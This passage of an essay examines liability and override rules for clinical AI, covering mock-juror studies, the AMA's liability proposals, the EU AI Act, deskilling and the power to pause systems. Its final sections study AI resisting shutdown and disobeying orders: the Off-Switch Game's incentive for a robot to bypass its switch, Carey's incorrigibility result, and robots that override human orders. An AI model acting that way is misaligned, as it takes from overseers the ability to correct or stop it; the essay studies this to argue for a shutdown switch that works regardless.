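It can be rational to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI found the bleed, because the AI's finding shows that the bleed was visible and that she had a warning. But jurors also know that the warning was correct, which she didn't know when she read the scan. Suppose a system flags 100 scans a year and only 10 of them show a real bleed. Someone who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 90 times, and someone who looked carefully first would do better still. Jurors see only a case in which she dismissed a correct flag, so learning the system's error rate gives them some idea of the other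 cases.

A newer experiment by Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, kept the radiologist's mistake the same and changed how she worked. AJMC (2026) describes a patient with signs of a stroke whose physician ordered a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that could make one worse. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent of mock jurors thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when she read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

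The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how she had reached it. That is encouraging, although more than half still found against her. A second look by the same person is also a modest safeguard, since she may see what she expects to see, and Bettelheim notes that radiologists may not have time to read scans twice.

An older experiment helps to separate whether a decision was good from whether it was customary. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, according to HealthExec's *Liability for following AI treatment recommendations not so clear-cut*. In each scenario, a physician chose the dose of a chemotherapy drug after an AI recommended either the usual dose or an unusual one. The physician accepted or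 rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

When the AI recommended the usual dose, a physician who accepted the advice faced a lower risk of liability than one who rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the usual dose did not similarly reduce the risk. If the participants had cared only about custom, the physician who gave the usual dose should have been clearly safer than the one who followed the AI. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer says that the threat of liability from following AI is smaller than one might expect. He advises physicians to accept its advice when in doubt, but not when they strongly believe it is wrong, because rejecting it could prevent harm.

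Mock jurors therefore seem to give some weight to custom, whether a machine agreed, and how carefully the physician worked. It is unclear how much they respond to the harm itself, because the patient was harmed in every version of all three experiments. Given what is known about outcome bias, the harm probably matters a good deal. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to judge a radiologist who dismissed the AI's warning and turned out to be right. In many European countries, judges decide these cases instead of jurors and may respond differently.

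### Dividing liability among physicians, hospitals and developers

Making the final decision can make a physician the natural person to blame. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, argued in 2025 that people see the human as controlling the technology, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to the physician. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position, in which physicians must rely on opaque tools and are fully accountable for the outcome.

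*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities avoided liability in an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause is easy to write, and it applies even if the physician had no practical way to check the tool's output.

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that would divide liability for harm from clinical AI differently. It would base liability on "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would be liable for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully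 exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These clauses make one party to a contract pay for claims against another.

The wrong blood sample shows how this could work. If a software fault attached another man's result to the 68-year-old's record, the developer should be responsible, and if the hospital connected the system to the wrong laboratory feed, the hospital should be. But if the other man's name was on the physician's screen and she didn't read it, she is partly responsible.

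In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

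In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and AI developers. He says that in most American states, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. AdvaMed's position concerns regulation more than lawsuits, but monitoring is also how a developer would learn of the errors for which the AMA wants it held responsible.

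Developers can also fairly object to being held liable when a physician overrides their system. If the system correctly recommended admission and the physician sent the patient home, she should be responsible for that decision under the AMA's own test, provided she could have used her judgement properly.

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would let states license a company to treat patients through AI, in some cases without a human supervising each patient's care. The company would have a provider–patient relationship with the people it treated, but its medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. The bill would also cap the damages that companies in a trial programme could owe for harms such as pain. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Utah has considered shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted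 prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

The AMA's shield could discourage justified overrides. A physician who follows the recommendation is clearly using the product as intended, but it is less clear that a physician who rejects it is. If the law protected only the first, all the legal risk would fall on physicians who override. The physician who had noticed the wrong name would then be legally safer if she kept quiet and followed the system. To avoid this, a law would have to define intended use to include rejecting the product's advice for a good reason.

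### What European law requires

EU law will require some AI systems to allow human overrides. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely.

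These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and the later one covers AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

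Even when it applies, Article 14 doesn't specify when a physician should override the system. A hospital could comply whether its physicians rejected the system's advice every day or never. The article warns about automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion.

The EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Either person can therefore block action on a match without showing that the machine is probably wrong. This makes sense if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency department, where doing nothing can kill the patient.

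Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let users override them, but it doesn't set a standard for when users should do so. If a physician in Germany rejected a correct recommendation and the patient died, a court could still ask whether a competent physician would have rejected it. She couldn't defend herself just by showing that the law required the system to allow the override.

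### Which decisions the law rewards

The threat of a lawsuit pushes physicians towards whichever choice looks more cautious, which isn't always the algorithm's. A needless admission keeps the patient overnight and takes up a hospital bed, but it seldom leads to a lawsuit, while a missed heart attack often might. If a physician thinks only of her own legal risk, her action threshold for admitting is therefore close to zero, even if the right one for her patients is 10 percent.

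The physician has a legal reason to admit patients whatever the system recommends, even when she has good evidence that a recommendation to admit is wrong. Suppose the system recommends sending 1,000 patients home and is wrong about 10 of them. Admitting them all would prevent 10 missed heart attacks but cause 990 needless admissions. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless admission, admitting everyone would cause 11 times as much harm as it would prevent. But the physician could be sued over the missed heart attacks and almost certainly not over the needless admissions. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations that raise costs and make patients anxious.

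Judge Hand suggested a better test in 1947, in another case about a barge. Under this test, someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For the 68-year-old, this means checking whether his risk is above the action threshold. If the threshold is 10 percent and his risk is 20 percent, discharging him would be negligent unless the physician had reason to think his risk was lower, or he understood the risk and chose to take it. If his risk is 5 percent, sending him home would be reasonable even if he had a heart attack that night.

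Courts seldom make such calculations in malpractice cases, and jurors don't need them, but jurors do need to hear how often the system is wrong when it gives this recommendation for similar patients, what information the physician had that the system lacked, and what reason she recorded at the time. The same evidence should decide the case if she deferred. Under such a rule, a physician who rejected the recommendation because of the wrong name would have a good defence even if the patient died, while one who saw the wrong name and followed the recommendation anyway would not have a good defence.

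Jurors can't easily ignore the outcome, since they can guess from the lawsuit that it was bad. An expert witness could at least assess the file before learning what happened to the patient or which side was paying. The court could then compare that opinion with those of experts who knew.

The rule could also give machines too much authority. If lawyers can cite a system's overall accuracy against anyone who disagreed with it, physicians will defer to systems even when the accuracy records don't cover patients like theirs. The side that relies on the record should therefore have to prove that it covers similar patients and the version of the system the hospital used. This requirement should apply both to a physician defending a decision to follow the system and to a family suing a physician who overrode it.

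Under any fair test of negligence, some injured patients will receive no compensation because the decision that harmed them was justified. This gives a sympathetic jury a reason to call a good decision negligent. New Zealand largely avoids this problem by compensating people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, so a family doesn't have to show that the physician should have followed the algorithm.

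## Who should hold the power to override or stop the machine

Reviewers and courts judge an override after the physician has made it. The hospital has to decide beforehand whether she may override the system, and under what conditions. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) between justifying a practice, such as punishment, and justifying a particular action that falls under it.

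A physician who sees another patient's name on a blood sample only has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to override the algorithm. The hospital has to consider how all its physicians would use the same permission, including those who are tired or overconfident. It can't permit only the correct overrides, because nobody knows at the time which ones are correct. Even a good rule will therefore allow some bad overrides, and a particular override can be justified even if the rule permitting it does more harm than good.

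Suppose a hospital forbids all overrides because its physicians' overrides usually make things worse, and then a physician notices that a sample has the wrong name on it. If the patient is in danger and she can't reach anyone who could make an exception, she would be right to break the rule. The hospital may still have been right to restrict overrides, but it should have foreseen mislabelled samples and made an exception for them.

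### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about how officials should supervise algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. The last group includes the proposal for the EU AI Act, the source of the Act's Article 14.

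Green argues that none of the three approaches works. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and most studies suggest that explanations and training don't prevent this.

Green also thinks these policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a bad tool look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence.

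Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people overseeing the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief later did the same. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the investigators, because the chief and the companies had chosen to use the system.

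An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova supports part of this argument. Participants were more willing to rely on an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The participants weren't professionals deciding about a patient or defendant, so a hospital can't assume that its physicians would do equally badly.

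### What Green would do instead

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can supervise it as the agency proposes. Developers would test that supervision with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval. After approval, the agency would keep tracking overrides.

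The right division of work depends, in his view, on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs individual discretion:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide |

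Where the table gives the decision "mostly or only" to people, the algorithm may play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Green does not recommend simply removing human oversight, but he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion. On such decisions, his view is close to Millar and Kerr's.

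Professionals may sometimes supervise algorithms better than Green's summary suggests. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent, though a smaller gap doesn't show that they picked the right families to investigate. But Lee and colleagues also cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

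Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet applicants who were randomly given the higher of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The officers may have corrected for the arbitrary part of the score by reading the essays and references, or they may have paid the score little attention. In the second case, Green could ask, as he does about *Loomis*, why the university needed the score.

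His proposal also sets a higher standard for the algorithm than for the people it would replace. When the evidence is unclear, he would leave the decision with people, even though nobody may have tested them either. If the algorithm is better, patients and defendants get worse decisions while the agency collects proof.

Green's grid would also leave the 68-year-old's case mostly to people, since deciding whether to admit him means weighing his risk against his wish to go home. A hospital can instead split the decision so that the system estimates the risk, and the patient and physician decide how much risk is acceptable. The hospital then uses the system for a task on which it has a track record, while people keep the discretion Green wants them to have.

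Finally, officials who approve a tool in advance cannot catch errors that arise later in individual cases, such as a blood sample that belongs to someone else. Green's argument is strongest against using overrides to excuse a tool that the agency should have rejected, and is much less helpful for deciding who may override a tool that deserved approval.

### Six rules for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital's system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and its physicians about 700, with independent errors. They disagree about 340 patients. In this invented example, the physicians' reasons for disagreeing are of three kinds:

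| Reason | Disagreements | Physician right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that a colleague could check | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A specific but debatable sign | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| A general impression | 260 | 30 | 230 |

The hospital could let physicians override the algorithm freely, require written reasons or a supervisor's approval, cap the number of overrides, let only physicians with a proven record override, or forbid overrides. The next table shows guesses about how physicians would behave under each of these rules, and under another that allows overrides only when they are based on checkable facts. Both kinds of mistake count as equally bad.

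| Rule | Overrides (facts + signs + impressions) | Right | Wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | 20 + 30 + 130 | 43 | 137 | 806 |
| Written reasons | 20 + 30 + 52 | 34 | 68 | 866 |
| Supervisor approval | 15 + 10 + 26 | 19 | 32 | 887 |
| Cap of 30, first come, first served | 3 + 5 + 22 | 7 | 23 | 884 |
| Cap of 30, saved for the best reasons | 20 + 10 + 0 | 20 | 10 | 910 |
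| Proven record only | 10 of any kind | 6 | 4 | 902 |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Checkable facts only | 20 + 0 + 0 | 16 | 4 | 912 |

The best rule here yields only 12 more correct decisions than the system alone, while free discretion yields 94 fewer. About 16 overrides based on general impressions would cancel the benefit of catching the wrong names. The hospital should therefore worry more about allowing bad overrides than about discouraging good ones.

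Free discretion is still the quickest rule, and it allows overrides for reasons nobody thought to list. It would suit a hospital whose physicians were nearly as accurate as the system, or a court that employed only the few bail judges who beat the algorithm.

Written reasons take little effort and give the hospital a record to learn from. Their effect in the table depends entirely on the guess that physicians would drop three in five of their impression-based overrides if they had to write down a reason such as "he looks well." Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

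Requiring approval for an override adds a second person's judgment, but it takes time, and some physicians with a good reason to override may not bother to ask. The Allegheny hotline staff compensated for many of the tool's errors even when they needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests that the requirement doesn't always deter justified overrides.

A cap works only if physicians save their overrides for the best reasons. If they use them as disagreements arise, they may have none left when someone notices a wrong name. Some regulators instead encourage overrides. Green reports that European and British guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if human reviewers agreed with the algorithm too often. Suppose a hospital responded by expecting physicians to override the algorithm for 5 percent of patients, or 50 out of 1,000. If only 20 of those overrides rested on a checkable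 fact and the other 30 on general impressions, the hospital would get about 889 decisions right, fewer than if it had banned overrides.

Letting physicians override the system based on their measured record follows Millar and Kerr's own principle that authority should go to whoever has shown better results. But a physician needs about 200 overrides to prove herself, and can't make them until she has permission. The hospital could get around this by asking physicians to record their disagreements while still following the system. Where the outcome later becomes clear, the hospital could count who was right without putting any patient at extra risk. Even then, the rule would wrongly stop a physician without a record from overriding the system when she notices that a sample is mislabelled.

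Forbidding overrides is simple and performs better than most of the alternatives in the table, but it leaves nobody able to act when the algorithm's output is absurd.

The best rule may depend on the direction of the override. If wrongly sending a patient home is nine times as bad as wrongly admitting one, a physician who wants to admit needs only a 10 percent chance of being right, the threshold from the earlier discussion of values. In the example, even general impressions are right in 30 cases out of 260, or about 12 percent. If that figure holds for patients the system would send home, the hospital could let physicians admit them freely as long as it had the beds. It could still require a checkable fact before anyone discharged a patient against the system's advice. Allegheny County's approval rule is one-sided in this way.

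### What happens to skill

These figures assume that physicians stay as accurate as they are now. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers had automated most of the work and left operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. Skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching may control the plant badly by hand. Yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could rely on what they had learned then, but later operators would never have learned it.

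Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, an operator asked to check the computer's decisions has no good way of telling which ones to reject. She called this an impossible task, and Green uses her phrase against human oversight policies. The phrase fits less well when the person has different information from the system, since someone can read a name on a label without being better than the system at diagnosing heart attacks.

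The best-known medical evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

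The doctors may have become less attentive when the AI wasn't there to help. But the study was not randomised, and it covered short periods in one country. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason.

A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

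| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI, so the experienced doctors may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer growths after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three found more. The trial also counted growths by estimated size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

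Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. This offers an emergency department only modest reassurance, because a physician who wants to override the system has probably used it earlier that day, which makes her situation similar to that of the Polish doctors.

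Even a moderate loss of accuracy would make her overrides less useful. If her accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent while the system's stayed at 90, she would be right in 6 of every 42 disagreements instead of 7 of every 34. To justify an override, a sign in her favour would then have to be more than 6 times as common when she was right as when the system was right, up from 3.9 times.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. A hospital can similarly have physicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's. That would give them practice and produce the record of disagreements the hospital needs to decide whom to trust.

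### Stopping without substituting

A physician who overrules the system makes a claim about a particular patient, but a hospital that pauses it for a day only returns the decisions to its physicians. Someone who can only stop the system can't steer it towards the result she prefers, so her mistakes and prejudices do less damage. A hospital can therefore let more people stop the system than overrule it.

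Stopping the machine is an adequate emergency default only where it leaves things in a tolerable state. When a hospital department pauses a diagnostic system, for example, its physicians can still diagnose patients. For a car in fast traffic, the default also has to cover what happens after the stop.

The power to stop a machine is also of little use if the machine can get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, studies this problem using a model of a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

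Let *u* be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for being switched off, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the person always chooses correctly, then

gain from waiting = E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

The robot's expected gain from leaving the switch alone can never be negative, because the person lets the good actions through and blocks the bad ones. The gain is zero if the robot is already certain whether the action is good. So the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

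In the following example, a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, except in the last row, where a bad one is worth −100. The last column assumes the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

| The robot's belief | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure the action is good | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
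| 90% sure | 8 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 90% sure, but a bad action is ten times worse | −1 | 0 | 9 | 3.3 |

The middle row matches the nine-against-seven example. Waiting for that person lowers the average result from 8 to 6, so a robot that reasoned this way would have an incentive to bypass its switch. In the last row, waiting is best even though the person is no more accurate than before. Giving a fallible person a switch is worthwhile when she can prevent something far worse than the delay or loss she might cause.

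The robot's choice also depends on its estimate of how likely it is to be right. If that estimate is wrong, it may ignore the person when her correction is most needed. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if programmers make mistakes in describing human values to such a robot, it can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. The shutdown switch should therefore work regardless of what the robot calculates.

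### What obedience costs

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares a robot that carries out every order literally with one that infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, then does what serves that best. If the person never gives a mistaken order, the second robot can't do better than the first. If she sometimes does, the second robot can do better by occasionally disobeying, provided it has the right model of her.

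Suppose a physician orders treatment for ten patients with small blood clots. Eight of her orders fit a strong wish to avoid bleeding, and two, given at the end of a long shift, don't. If those two were slips, an obedient system would carry them out, while a system that inferred her goals from her orders would correct them. But she may have given them because those patients had told her they feared a clot more than a bleed. If the second system's model left out patients' fears, it would override two good decisions.

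In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeyed too often when its model left out something the person cared about, but stayed more obedient when its model included irrelevant considerations. They suggest checking whether a robot would disobey its first few orders. It has little evidence for disobeying that early, so if it would, its model is probably wrong. They favour robots that can sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

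The power to override or stop a machine protects people mainly against one that is wrong about their aims. A hospital can measure how often a system correctly predicts heart attacks, but it has no comparable record of how often the system correctly identifies what patients want. An excellent diagnostic record is a good reason to trust the system's estimate of a patient's risk, but a much weaker reason to let it ignore an order to stop.

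Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, strongly favors obedience. It bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The magazine THE Journal reported that the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models.

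The draft accepts the drawback that Milli and colleagues identified, since a model that follows it would stop when an authorised person told it to, even if it was about to place the correct admission order. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the code to guide its models from 2027. Nobody can therefore know yet how well the models will follow it. A hospital that used such a model would still need a way to cut it off from the ordering system.

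### Keeping a switch on a better machine

The strongest reason to keep a stop power over a machine with a better record is that the record may no longer apply. Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients a day. The system normally gets 90 right and the physicians 70, so a needless one-day pause costs 20 correct decisions. Now suppose that the laboratory has changed a test, that the system has fallen to 50 without anyone noticing, and that the fault would otherwise last 30 days. The hospital would get 1,500 decisions right out of 3,000. If it paused the system for a day, repaired it and switched it back on, it would get 70 + (29 × 90) = 2,680 right, or 1,180 more. The action threshold for pausing is then

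20 ÷ (20 + 1,180) = 1 in 60

When both mistakes are equally bad, a physician needs a better than even chance of being right to override one recommendation. To justify a pause, her suspicion of a fault needs only a better than 1 in 60 chance of being correct, provided that a day is long enough to find and repair it. The standard for a pause is lower because the check helps every later patient. She can be right to report that the system has recommended admission for everyone since noon even if she has no idea what is wrong with the 68-year-old.

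Pausing a working system does harm, because the people who decide during the pause make more mistakes than the system would. Ten needless one-day pauses in a month would lead to 200 more mistakes. At the crash rates reported for Waymo, pausing driverless cars would lead to about three more crashes with an injury for every million miles that passengers travelled with human drivers instead. A regulator that suspects a fault in one software version, or on one kind of road, should pause only that version, or driving on that kind of road, if it can.

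A short pause does little harm if the alarm is false, so the hospital can let any clinician pause the system, as long as the pause ends after a fixed time unless someone with more information extends it. Restarting the system after a suspected fault should be harder, because a hurried restart puts every later patient at risk. Neither the vendor nor a manager whose budget depends on the system should make that decision. Under Green's proposal, the body that approves the system could set the conditions for suspending and restarting it at the time of approval.

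The hospital also has to keep its physicians able to work without the system. If their accuracy fell from 70 to 50 percent through lack of practice, pausing the system needlessly for a day would result in 40 fewer correct decisions instead of 20. If the system's accuracy had also fallen to 50 percent, pausing it would not help anyone that day, because the physicians would do no better. Any benefit would depend on how quickly someone could repair it.
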